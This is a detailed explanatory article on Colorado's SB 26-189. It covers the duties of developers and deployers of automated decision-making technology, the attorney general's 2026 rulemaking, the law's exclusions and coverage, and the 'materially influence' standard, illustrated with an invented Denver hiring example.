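# What Colorado's SB 26-189 requires of companies that use automated decision-making technology

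## The law, what it replaced and the rules that complete it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), or the Act, regulates companies that use software to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance and a few other essentials. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions that companies make from January 1, 2027. It imposes duties on the businesses that make, sell or use these tools, but it does not ban any kind of software or require a license to use it. The business that makes or sells the tool (the "developer") must give its customers documentation about what the tool is for and where it fails. The business that uses the tool (the "deployer") must tell people about it beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. That person, whom the Act calls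 a "consumer" even when they are applying for a job, can then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

Automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, which someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. An ADMT becomes a "covered ADMT" when a deployer uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. A consequential decision concerns one of seven covered domains: education, employment, residential real estate, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

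In an invented example, a Denver employer buys a résumé-ranking tool, and 200 people apply for a job. The tool scores one applicant 61 out of 100 and ranks that applicant 140th. The recruiter reads only the top 20 résumés, and on March 1, 2027 the employer rejects the applicant without anyone having opened the applicant's résumé. The company that sold the tool is the developer, the employer is the deployer and the applicant is the consumer. Whether the Act applies depends on the date of the rejection. It would cover this decision even if the employer had bought the tool in 2025, but it would not cover the same rejection on December 31, 2026.

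### The 2024 Act and its replacement

Colorado had already passed a law on this subject, SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act (the 2024 Act from here on). It required developers of what it termed high-risk artificial intelligence systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* dates the Act to May 17, 2024 and counts Colorado as the first US state with a comprehensive law of this kind. According to the National Law Review, Governor Polis signed it only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it.

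Replacing the 2024 Act took two years, and legislators deadlocked repeatedly. One bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have repealed the 2024 provisions and regulated "algorithmic decision systems" instead, but it did not pass. Legislators did agree on a delay, and an amending bill moved the Act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

In fall 2025 Polis convened a working group, which in March 2026 produced a complete draft bill, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The legislature adopted that framework largely intact, according to the National Law Review. The two texts define ADMT similarly, but the draft refers to technology that processes "personal information" and the Act to "personal data", a term from Colorado's existing privacy statute. Polis signed the bill less than seven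 weeks before the 2024 Act was due to take effect, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was challenging the 2024 Act in court.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act leaves out the 2024 Act's mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and duty of reasonable care. It also leaves out the reports that companies would have owed the attorney general within 90 days. Instead of looking for discrimination in its systems and managing the risk, as the 2024 Act would have required, a company mostly has to keep documentation, make disclosures and reconsider decisions. The older anti-discrimination laws still apply to its decisions.

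### Where each duty sits

The Act repeals and rewrites Part 17 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which now has nine sections.

| Section | What it contains | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 6-1-1701 | Definitions | |
| 6-1-1702 | Documentation for deployers, notice of material updates, records for three years | Developer |
| 6-1-1703 | Records for three years after each decision | Deployer |
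| 6-1-1704 | Notice before the tool is in use; disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Deployer |
| 6-1-1705 | Correction of personal data; human review and reconsideration | Deployer, at the consumer's request |
| 6-1-1706 | Enforcement, the 60-day chance to cure a violation, optional rulemaking | Attorney general |
| 6-1-1707 | Division of fault in discrimination suits; limits on indemnity clauses | Courts and contracting parties |
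| 6-1-1708 | Special treatment of insurers, health-care entities and medical devices | |
| 6-1-1709 | No new private right to sue; compliance is no defense under other laws | |

The table does not show that the special provisions for lenders are in 1704 and those for schools are split between 1704 and 1705, while those for the other sectors are in 1708.

SB 26-189's insurance and health-care provisions are in section 6-1-1708. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) gives the same number to HB 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, which passed in the same session and sets duties for companies that run chatbots. A citation to "6-1-1708" can therefore refer to either law. Presumably one of them will be renumbered.

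### What the attorney general has to write, and what the attorney general may write

The statute lacks detail in some places where companies most need it. For example, it requires a plain-language description of the role the tool played in a decision but doesn't specify how much the description must explain about how the tool works. The legislature left such questions to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who heads the Colorado Department of Law.

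The act requires two sets of rules by January 1, 2027. The first, under section 1704(4), covers the disclosures that follow an adverse outcome. It may specify which data a deployer must list, set standards for describing the tool's role, give examples for particular sectors and explain how the disclosures fit with notices that other laws already require. The second, under section 1705(3), covers the consumer's rights to correction and human review.

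All other rules are optional. Section 1706(5) allows the attorney general to adopt rules necessary to implement and clarify Part 17, including rules that clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. Whether a tool falls under the Act depends on this phrase, so a rule clarifying it may matter more in practice than either mandatory rule.

The legislature gave the Department $46,190 for all this work in the fiscal year that began in July 2026, assuming the Department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

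### From the June questions to the October hearing

The Colorado Department of Law (2026) began the rulemaking in June with a paper of topics and questions. It accepted informal comments from June 15 to July 13 through a public portal, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). On August 11 the Department filed proposed rules (the "August draft"), numbered 4 CCR 904-6, with the Secretary of State.

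The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) left open the biggest question, which is what standard to use for "materially influence." The Department set out two standards and asked the public which to adopt. It also asked who should carry the deployer's duties when an outside vendor runs the tool, and whether developers should have to disclose their testing. Comments received by September 4 could shape a revised draft, which the Department promised by September 23.

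The revised version, called the interim draft, came out on October 6, less than three weeks before written comments closed and the public hearing opened on October 26. It adopts the second of the two standards and renumbers the August draft's rules. Rule 6 now covers material influence, so adverse-outcome disclosures move from Rule 6 to Rule 7 and consumer rights from Rule 7 to Rule 8.

Both drafts serve two statutes at once. The Chatbot Safety Act requires companies that run conversational AI services to estimate users' ages, disclose that the user is talking to an AI, protect minors, prepare for users who express suicidal thoughts and report to the attorney general every year. It does not require any rules, but the Department decided to write some anyway and put them in the same document. In the August draft Rules 8 to 13 are about chatbots, and the buyer of a résumé-ranking tool can skip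 them. (The Department's statement of basis has Polis signing the chatbot law on May 29, while the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives July 1. Either way it starts on January 1, 2027.)

At the end of the comment period, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the tight schedule and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay instead asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

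No final rules had appeared by late November 2026. In *A view from DC*, published on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared Colorado's law with California's regulations on the same kind of technology. The article described California's rules as final and took Colorado's duties from the statute. The interim draft is therefore the best available guide to what Colorado's rules will require, but it can still change.

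### What happens on January 1 if the rules are late

The Act takes effect on January 1 whether or not the attorney general has finished the rulemaking. Section 5 of the bill sets the date without reference to the rules, although Davis Polk describes it as conditional on their completion. If the attorney general misses the deadline, deployers will owe notices, disclosures and human review under the statute alone, so an employer that waits for final rules before preparing is taking a risk.

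The interim draft keeps the same date for the rules themselves. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects that companies will see the final text only shortly before they have to follow it. The Department addressed this concern in its cover letter to the interim draft, saying that the attorney general will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replies that the letter does not bind later enforcement decisions and neither defines those words nor gives examples. Both points seem right. The Chamber's preferred remedy, a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules come out, is harder to defend, because the attorney general can postpone duties that exist only in the rules but has no evident power to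 postpone those in the Act itself. Crenshaw partly concedes this by asking the Department to state on the record if it lacks that power and, if so, to write the lenient enforcement policy into the rules.

### Whether the power to write the optional rules exists yet

The Act has two starting dates, and its drafters may have overlooked the optional rules when setting them. Most of the Act begins on January 1, 2027, but under Section 5 a handful of provisions took effect when Polis signed it, so that preparations could start. Two of these, 1704(4) and 1705(3), order the mandatory rules, as expected. A third, 1706(6), preserves a litigant's ability to bring other parties into a lawsuit under Colorado's rules of civil procedure. It has nothing to do with rulemaking and no obvious reason to start early.

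The optional rulemaking power is in the adjacent subsection, 1706(5), which section 5 does not mention. This looks like a numbering error, perhaps from an amendment that shifted the subsections, but a court would start from the text as enacted. Under that text, the Department spent the second half of 2026 drafting rules on "materially influence" under a power that does not take effect until the day those rules are supposed to apply.

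The Department's notice nevertheless cites 1706(5), along with four other sources of authority. Two are the mandatory provisions. The third is section 6-1-108(1), a standing power to make rules for administering the Consumer Protection Act as a whole. The fourth is section 6-1-1707 "as enacted by SB24-205", which gave the attorney general a general power to make rules for the old Part 17. In the new Part 17, that number belongs to the section on liability. The Department does not explain why it can still use a power from a law the legislature has replaced. It probably reasons that section 5 postpones the repeal of the old Part 17 along with nearly everything else, so the old power survives until the end of 2026. That reading would also leave the 2024 Act's duties formally in force from June 30, although Zweifel-Keegan describes that law as "never implemented".

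The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) is also inconsistent on this point. Rule 1.1 lists 1706(5) among the sources of authority, but Rule 2.1 omits it and relies on the old 1707 and the two mandatory provisions.

None of this affects the mandatory rules, because the authority to write them has been in force since May. The Department has a decent argument that it can also write the rule on "materially influence", even without 1706(5). The duty to disclose and the right to human review both arise only where a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision, so a rule that clarifies the phrase also clarifies the two sections on which the attorney general must write rules. The argument is weaker for rules on what developers have to document, because section 1702 has no rulemaking order of its own and connects to the mandatory rules only where a deployer needs the developer's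 information to make its disclosures. For those rules, the Department would have to rely on the old 1707 or on its standing power under 6-1-108(1). A challenger would answer that the Department can't use a general power to write rules early when the legislature specifically postponed its authority to write them.

The objection is technical, and the attorney general could probably remove it by readopting the optional rules once 1706(5) takes effect. Until then, a company could use it to challenge any of those rules in court. The August draft includes a severability clause, Rule 1.2, which is meant to keep the remaining rules in force if a court strikes down part of the set.

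## Which tools, decisions and organizations are covered

The definitions in section 1701 determine whether SB 26-189 applies to a company. The company must be a developer or deployer of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and the technology's output must materially influence a consequential decision about a consumer. A separate rule sets the test for material influence.

The statute contains most of what a company needs to determine what is covered, and the attorney general's rules add a little. The attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19, 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an article about hiring. They replace the interim draft. The August draft included a few definitions that affect coverage, but the attorney general revised the rules twice after that, so a company that wants to rely on one of those definitions should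 check the adopted version.

### What counts as ADMT

SB 26-189 defines ADMT broadly. The output that the technology computes from personal data can be a score, a ranking or "other information". The technology doesn't have to use artificial intelligence, so a program that gives applicants two points for a degree and one for each year of experience can be ADMT, just as a neural network can.

The Denver employer's tool plainly qualifies, because the recruiter uses its ranking to choose which résumés to open.

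Personal data means information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person. It does not include de-identified or publicly available information, according to IRMI's *Colorado automated decision making law definitions and developer obligations*. A landlord's screening tool that used only public records would therefore arguably fall outside the Act, but a tool that also uses the rental application processes personal data.

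The output only has to "make, guide or assist" a decision. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this low threshold with California's regulations, which apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. California's regulations don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The same software is still ADMT in Colorado because it assists the reviewer. An employer that designed its hiring process around California's test therefore can't assume that the process is outside Colorado's law, although what the reviewer does is relevant to whether the output materially influences the decision.

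Companies may also have to reconcile two definitions within Colorado. FPF, a privacy think tank, asked the Department to align the scope and definition of ADMT with the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, to make complying with both easier.

### Utilities, spreadsheets and summaries

The Act lists fourteen technologies that are not ADMT. Most are infrastructure, such as firewalls, web hosting and spam filters. The list also includes calculators, databases and spreadsheets, which are less obvious exclusions because people use them to make decisions about other people.

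A spreadsheet qualifies for the exclusion only if it requires human analysis and does not use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. For example, if an employer enters applicants' qualifications into a spreadsheet, a formula adds up points, and a manager analyzes the results, the spreadsheet is not ADMT. The exclusion no longer applies if the employer connects the spreadsheet to an email system that rejects everyone below 70 points, because human analysis is no longer required. It also stops applying if the employer turns on a language-model feature to grade cover letters.

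This exclusion does not cover the same points formula in a purpose-built web application, because a web application is not a spreadsheet. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments on the interim draft, Crenshaw asked the attorney general to confirm that tools applying criteria people set in advance, such as "if-then" cutoffs, are not covered ADMT, since they "exercise no discretion of their own". The statute gives this request little support. Its definition requires computation, not discretion, and the legislature would hardly have needed to exclude spreadsheets without machine learning if all software without machine learning were already outside the Act. A fixed cutoff can also decide an application more completely than a score that a recruiter is free to ignore. The interim draft took consistently applied cutoffs into account, but as evidence about material influence.

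The Act also excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. (The text reads "for human review of administrative processing", where "of" is probably a slip for "or".) A recruiter who has software condense each résumé to a paragraph is not using ADMT. If the software adds "strong candidate", it is no longer only summarizing but also making a recommendation. Similarly, software that sorts résumés by predicted job performance, rather than by date of arrival, is ranking them and not just organizing them.

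The definition of "consequential decision" similarly excludes the use of ADMT to summarize or organize information, provided that the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

This leaves a gap for tools that summarize. A language model that condenses a three-page résumé must omit some of it. If it omits the applicant's most relevant job, a recruiter who reads only the summary may reject the applicant for lacking experience, and the model will have influenced the decision about as much as a low score would have. An applicant could argue that choosing what to include is an "inference" about relevance, but that word appears only in the exclusion from "consequential decision". The exclusion from ADMT has no such condition, and a tool that meets either exclusion is not covered.

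### When a recruiter pastes résumés into a general chatbot

The third exclusion from ADMT covers general chatbots, meaning technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for use in a consequential decision, and the chatbot is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in such a decision.

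Suppose the Denver employer had no ranking tool, and the recruiter instead pasted all 200 résumés into a general chatbot and asked for the best 20. If the provider's policy allows hiring decisions, perhaps as long as a human checks them, the exclusion does not apply, because the policy does not prohibit the use. If the policy forbids hiring decisions, the recruiter has broken it. The employer could then argue, awkwardly, that the chatbot is not ADMT because the policy prohibited this use, and that the employer therefore has no obligations to the applicants.

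This argument probably fails. The exclusion doesn't apply if the chatbot is "intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and the recruiter is a person who intended that use. The employer could answer that only the provider's intentions count, because the neighboring words, such as "advertised" and "marketed", describe what sellers do. But section 1707, on liability, refers to uses that were intended or marketed "by the developer", so the legislature knew how to refer to the developer alone. Another problem for the employer is that the exclusion begins by describing technology that communicates with consumers, and this chatbot communicated with a recruiter about them.

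Under section 1702(3), a developer owes documentation only for a tool that someone marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to materially influence consequential decisions. A provider whose policy forbids using its chatbot for such decisions can argue that it did not offer the chatbot for them. The employer would then owe its applicants everything a deployer owes, without any documentation from the company that built the model. A recruiter who asks the same chatbot only for a neutral summary of each résumé can instead rely on the exclusion for summaries, regardless of the provider's policy.

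### The seven domains

Several of the seven covered domains have limits that are easy to miss.

| Covered domain | Limits or additions in the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Enrollment or an education opportunity | A college cuts a student's scholarship because of a score |
| Employment | Must create, or be able to create, an employer-employee relationship | An employer ranks résumés and rejects those at the bottom |
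| Residential real estate | Lease or purchase, in Colorado only | A leasing company turns down an application for an apartment |
| Financial or lending services | None in the statute | A bank closes a customer's checking account |
| Insurance | Includes underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims | An insurer's software recommends refusing a claim for roof damage |
| Health care | Health-care services | Software picks which patients can see a specialist |
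| Essential government services and public benefits | Includes decisions on eligibility and renewal | Software recommends reducing a household's energy subsidy |

The examples show only that a decision falls within a domain. Special provisions relieve many insurers, health-care organizations, lenders and schools of some or all of the duties.

The employment domain covers only employer-employee relationships, a limit that matters most to people who work through apps. If a delivery platform's software removes a courier who is an independent contractor, the decision falls outside the domain. A court could reach a different result if it found that the courier was legally an employee. The real estate domain covers only homes in Colorado, not shops or offices.

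The statute does not define "financial or lending service". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, defined it with a list: credit and loans, sending or exchanging money, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, and installment plans. The list does not include investment advice or brokerage accounts. If the adopted rules keep the list, a brokerage that uses software to turn away customers would have a good argument that the Act does not apply to that decision.

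### Access, selection and price

Within a domain, the definition of "consequential decision" has two parts. The first covers any decision, determination or action that "relates to" the provision of something in the domain, or to a consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for it. The second covers prices and terms.

"Relates to" is a loose connection. It covers the Denver employer's choice of which 20 résumés to read, even though nobody has yet decided whom to hire. Before the Department had written any rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned that the Act could cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity", but Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" than the 2024 Act. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Davis Polk's rests largely on the duties that the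 legislature removed, while the Chamber was worried about how many activities could trigger the duties that remain.

The test for differences in price or terms is stricter. A company that charges one person more than another, or offers worse terms, makes a consequential decision only if the difference is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny the person's access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. A landlord whose software adds $10 to one tenant's monthly rent probably does not meet that standard, but a larger difference can. In one of the August draft's examples, a tenant has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software scored the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. The Department treated this as an adverse outcome that the landlord would have to explain. It did not specify how large a difference must be, and the same deposit could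 inconvenience one applicant and make the apartment unaffordable for another.

Both limbs mention compensation. An employer's use of software to set salaries involves decisions about "compensation for" employment, so those decisions fall under the first limb whether or not the pay is low enough to keep anyone out of the job. The mention of compensation in the pricing limb therefore looks redundant, but an employer would be unwise to read it as limiting the first limb.

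The Act does not cover personalized prices for groceries, flights or concert tickets, however much the prices differ, because none of these purchases is in a covered domain.

### Activities that do not count as consequential decisions

The Act then excludes a series of activities from the definition, some of them conditionally. Routine scheduling, customer service triage, classroom personalization and similar low-stakes processes are outside the Act only if they do not materially influence someone's access, selection, pay or price. A tool that finds a free hour for an interview meets this condition, but one that allocates shifts may not, because it determines how much hourly employees earn. The Act already applies only to ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision, so these conditional exclusions mostly give examples and remove little from its scope.

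The exclusion for advertising, marketing, search, content moderation and "differentiated product recommendations" has no such condition, and it takes much more out of the Act's coverage. If an employer's advertising software shows a job ad mainly to men under 40, the women and older men who never see it get no notice or explanation under the Act, though discrimination laws may still apply to the employer.

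A vendor of recruiting software might stretch "search" further by arguing that its product searches a pool of candidates and merely displays the results as a ranked list. This argument is weak for the Denver employer's tool, because the 200 people applied for a particular job and the Act repeatedly names rankings and scores as outputs that count. It is stronger for software that searches professional profiles for people who have not applied, though the statute does not settle the point.

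SB 26-189 excludes cybersecurity, anti-money-laundering and counter-terrorist-financing controls, compliance with economic sanctions, and fraud prevention. The sanctions exclusion applies to facial recognition only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity.

Under these exclusions, whether the Act applies to a bank's decision can depend on the reason for it. The Act does not apply if a bank closes an account because its anti-money-laundering software flagged a transfer, but it can apply if the bank closes the same account because a model predicted that the customer would be unprofitable. The customer may have no way of knowing which reason the bank had.

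The fraud exclusion is also ambiguous. It refers to "identity verification, consumer identification, monitoring, and reporting controls required under state or federal law". If "required under state or federal law" applies to the whole list, a landlord who buys a fraud score voluntarily has more difficulty using the exclusion. If it applies only to reporting controls, the landlord's score is outside the Act. The exclusion begins with fraud prevention in general and then lists these controls as things it includes, which favors the landlord. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to tools that produce one score for both fraud and ability to pay, and a company that uses such a score to judge ability to pay should not rely on the exclusion.

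### Who is a consumer

The Act extends the definition of "consumer" in Colorado's privacy statute to include employees, job applicants who are Colorado residents, and individuals whose access, eligibility or opportunity "in Colorado" a business evaluates in a consequential decision.

An applicant who lives in Denver is a consumer. One who lives in Nebraska and applies for the same Denver job is not a Colorado resident but does seem to belong to the last group, because the opportunity is in Colorado. The residency requirement for job applicants still has a purpose under this reading, because it matters for jobs elsewhere. For example, a Colorado resident who applies for a job in Utah is a consumer as long as the Utah employer does business in Colorado.

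Remote work is less clear. If the Nebraska applicant would do the job from home in Omaha for the Denver company, a court would have to decide where the opportunity is, and the Act contains no guidance on this. For most employers, it is more practical to treat all applicants for a job alike, because sorting 200 people by home address would be more trouble than sending all of them the notices.

### Who is a developer

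A business becomes a developer if it makes or sells a covered ADMT, as the vendor of the résumé-ranking tool did. It also becomes one if it makes a component that it designs, markets or contracts for use in a covered ADMT, or if it deliberately modifies an ADMT in a way that materially changes the system's intended, documented or contracted use and makes it a covered ADMT. A consultant who only fixed bugs in a tool or made it faster would not become a developer.

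Modification by another company can also relieve a tool's original maker of a developer's duties. Suppose a company sells software that sorts customer complaints by urgency, and an unaffiliated consultancy rebuilds it to rank job applicants and sells the result. The consultancy, not the original company, is the developer of the hiring tool. If a customer instead misuses the unmodified complaint software on résumés, this exclusion does not apply, but the original company still owes no documentation for a use it never marketed, configured or contracted for. This is true even if the company learns of the misuse, because under section 1702(5) awareness triggers a developer's duties only when the customer's use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses.

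A component maker is not a developer if someone integrated the component into a covered ADMT without the maker's "actual knowledge". This protects a company whose general text-extraction module ends up in hiring software without its knowledge. It also gives makers a reason not to ask customers what they are building, since a maker that should have known but didn't is still protected. A maker that advertises a module for screening applicants would find it hard to claim it didn't know about that use.

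The August draft added a category that is not in the statute. As the law blog Byte Back (2026) noted, the draft extended obligations to "midstream developers", companies that build covered ADMT into their own covered product and supply it to others. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models and sells it to customers, who then add their own data. Such a company is already a developer under the statute if it sells the application for hiring or lending decisions. The draft would have required it to collect documentation from upstream companies and pass it on.

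The example does not fit the draft's definition of a midstream developer well. To meet that definition, a developer must integrate a component that is itself covered ADMT. A general language model often won't be covered, particularly if its maker forbids consequential uses. The draft's phrase "to the extent possible" allows for cases where there is no documentation to collect.

### Deployers, and companies that build their own tools

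A deployer is a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT. The August draft defined "deploy" as using the tool in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. Neither definition depends on who made or owns the tool, or whether anyone paid for it. If an employer hires a recruiting agency that runs the software and sends back a shortlist, both can plausibly be deployers, because the agency uses the tool to select people and the employer relies on the selection.

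A company that builds a hiring tool for its own use is not a developer, and so has no documentation to write for customers, as long as it does not make the tool available to another person for consequential decisions. The Act counts use by affiliates as internal, so a parent company can share the tool with its subsidiaries without becoming a developer. A company that uses its own tool is still a deployer, and it owes applicants the same notices, disclosures and human review as a company that bought its software. If it later licenses the tool to another employer, it becomes a developer as well.

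The exclusion makes one disclosure duty unclear for companies that build their own tools. After an adverse outcome, a deployer must let the consumer request details such as the tool's name, version and sources of personal data, "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". Read literally, this clause would excuse a company that built its own tool, because no separate developer sends it information, even though it already has the details. The more sensible reading is that the clause excuses only deployers whose vendor did not supply the information, and the attorney general will probably read it that way.

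### Out-of-state companies, small firms and public agencies

A developer or deployer must be "doing business in Colorado" to be covered, a phrase that section 1701 does not define. A company can do business in Colorado without having a headquarters or office there. A California vendor that sells hiring software to Denver employers very likely qualifies. It is less certain whether a foreign company qualifies if it supplies a component to that vendor but has no Colorado customers.

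The Act has no exemption for small businesses, so a ten-person Colorado company that ranks applicants with a $50-a-month subscription has the same basic duties as a national bank. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the Act applies to nonprofits too. California's regulations, by contrast, don't cover a business that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

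It is less clear whether the Act applies to public agencies. One of the seven domains is essential government services and public benefits, which expressly includes decisions on eligibility and renewal. Government agencies make most of these decisions. But the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which is an unnatural description of a state benefits office, and Part 17 does not define "person". The Act also makes each violation a deceptive trade practice, which under the Consumer Protection Act a person commits in the course of a "business, vocation, or occupation".

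An agency could argue from this that the domain covers only private contractors that determine eligibility on the government's behalf. The argument isn't frivolous, because the domain would still cover some decisions, but the education provisions count against it. They let a deployer that is subject to the federal student-privacy law use its existing procedures, including "any applicable district complaint or appeal process". Those words make most sense if the legislature thought of public school districts as deployers. If a school district can do business in Colorado within the meaning of the Act, a benefits agency presumably can too.

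The better reading is therefore that public agencies are deployers, although the definition does not explicitly name them. Until a court decides, an agency that buys an eligibility tool would be safer giving the notices. A private contractor that uses such a tool to determine eligibility has no similar argument that it falls outside the definition, because it is doing business in Colorado on any reading.

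## When a tool's output "materially influences" a decision

Most disputes about whether SB 26-189 applies will probably concern the phrase "materially influence". In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in August 2026 that "everything else in the law turns on that phrase". The definition of ADMT is broad enough that a hiring score or a credit score nearly always meets it, and people can usually tell whether a decision is about a job or a loan. It is much harder to tell how much the score mattered to the person who decided.

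"Materially influences" describes how someone uses a tool, not how the tool works. The same résumé-ranking software may be a covered ADMT at one employer but not at another. The developer's documentation, the deployer's notices, the consumer's right to human review and the Act's provisions on liability for discrimination all depend on whether the tool is covered.

### Two conditions and an exclusion

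Under SB 26-189, an output must meet two conditions to "materially influence" a decision. First, someone must use it as a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning a factor large enough to matter legally. Second, it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

An output can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a landlord thinks hard about an applicant's screening score, then rejects the applicant because someone else signed the lease that morning. The landlord gave the score real weight, but it had no effect on the outcome.

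The Act also excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". For example, if a manager decides all the applications and an assistant then files the rejected ones in order of their scores, the assistant's use of the scores is clerical.

The phrase "affects the outcome" is ambiguous. On a strict reading, an output affects the outcome only if the decision would have been different without it. ZwillGen, another law firm, leans toward this reading when it paraphrases the condition as whether the output "actually affects the outcome". But "actually" is not in the statute, whose list treats ranking people, or changing how someone decides, as a way of affecting the outcome.

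The strict reading would also leave very few people protected. When 200 people apply for one job, the employer will reject 199 of them whatever software it uses, and hardly any of the 199 could prove they would otherwise have been hired. The looser reading fits the list and the Act's purpose better.

### The standards the Department offered in August

Many early commenters had asked for a rule on this phrase, and in its August notice the Colorado Department of Law offered two. Both start from the same presumption. If an output constrains the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation or other inference, the Department would presume that it materially influenced the decision when:

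- the output is about the person whom the decision concerns;
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or someone used it to screen the information that reached the decision-maker; and
- the output is consistent with the outcome.

"Other inference" means an opinion, characterization or other conclusion that is not objective. If software reports that an applicant has held three jobs in four years, that output is a fact, but the label "job-hopper" would be an inference.

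Under the presumption, the deployer must produce evidence. A deployer that has none cannot rebut it, even if its recruiter ignored the score. The two standards differ in what a deployer has to show.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A de minimis factor is | one with only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome | one that is not a "substantial factor" in the decision |
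| If other factors mattered more | That alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a "significantly larger role" |
| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never viewed it, decided against it, or applied a documented cutoff such as a minimum GPA; other persuasive evidence of independent judgment | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with that information, and the decision-maker had the authority and the subject knowledge to decide on it |

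Under Standard 1, a deployer mostly has to show that the output played no part in the decision. Under Standard 2, it can admit that the decision-maker used the output if it can show that their own work mattered much more. Suppose a loan officer sees a poor risk score, spends an hour on the applicant's tax returns and bank statements, and then denies the loan. The bank would have a good case under Standard 2, but it would have trouble under Standard 1 because the officer saw the score first and agreed with it.

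Standard 2 is easier for most businesses, but it calls for more kinds of proof because the items on its list are joined by "and" rather than the "or" used in Standard 1's list. The Department introduced both lists as evidence that "may" be relevant, so a business missing one item would not necessarily fail. Still, a business under Standard 2 should expect questions about all four items.

Standard 1 is closer to the statute's ordinary meaning. "De minimis" usually means trifling, and a factor can be well above trifling without being substantial. The legislature could have written "substantial" here, as it did elsewhere in the Act in its definition of an "intentional and substantial modification". The best textual argument for Standard 2 is that the Act separately excludes incidental and trivial uses, and much of that exclusion is redundant if "de minimis" also means trivial or incidental.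 This argument is weaker because legislatures often repeat themselves to be safe.

### From the interim draft to the adopted rule

The Department nevertheless chose Standard 2 for the interim draft of October 6. Crenshaw (2026), commenting for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported the choice and described the draft's provisions. Rule 2.2 defined a de minimis factor and contained the "significantly larger role" test. Rule 6.1(A) contained the presumption, which still applied only if the output was consistent with the outcome, and Rule 6.2 gave examples. Rule 6.1(B) recognized three ways to rebut the presumption: hard cutoffs that the deployer applies consistently, independent review of substantial information, and other evidence from the time of the decision. The cutoffs came from Standard 1.

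The rules the attorney general adopted on November 19 moved the presumption to Rule 6.2 and the examples to Rule 6.3. They were still not final in early December, according to Staney, whose article quotes the main parts. The evidence that can rebut the presumption largely follows Standard 2: an independent review of substantial information other than the output, by someone with the authority and expertise to conduct it. Unlike the August version, the adopted text says the reviewer must also have had "the time reasonably necessary". It also lists, as rebuttal evidence, proof that the deployer made a decision inconsistent with the output.

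In one of the adopted examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption arises because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with. Staney quotes Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

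Unlike a review, a hard cutoff can make the tool's score irrelevant. Suppose a college gives a scholarship only to students with a GPA of at least 3.0 and has applied that minimum to everyone for years. It rejects a student with a 2.8 whom its software also scored poorly. Under the interim draft, the college could point to the GPA rule, which would have excluded the student anyway. An employer could not rely in the same way on a written policy of rejecting everyone the tool scores below 70, because that cutoff uses the tool's own output and only "other" factors counted under the August text.

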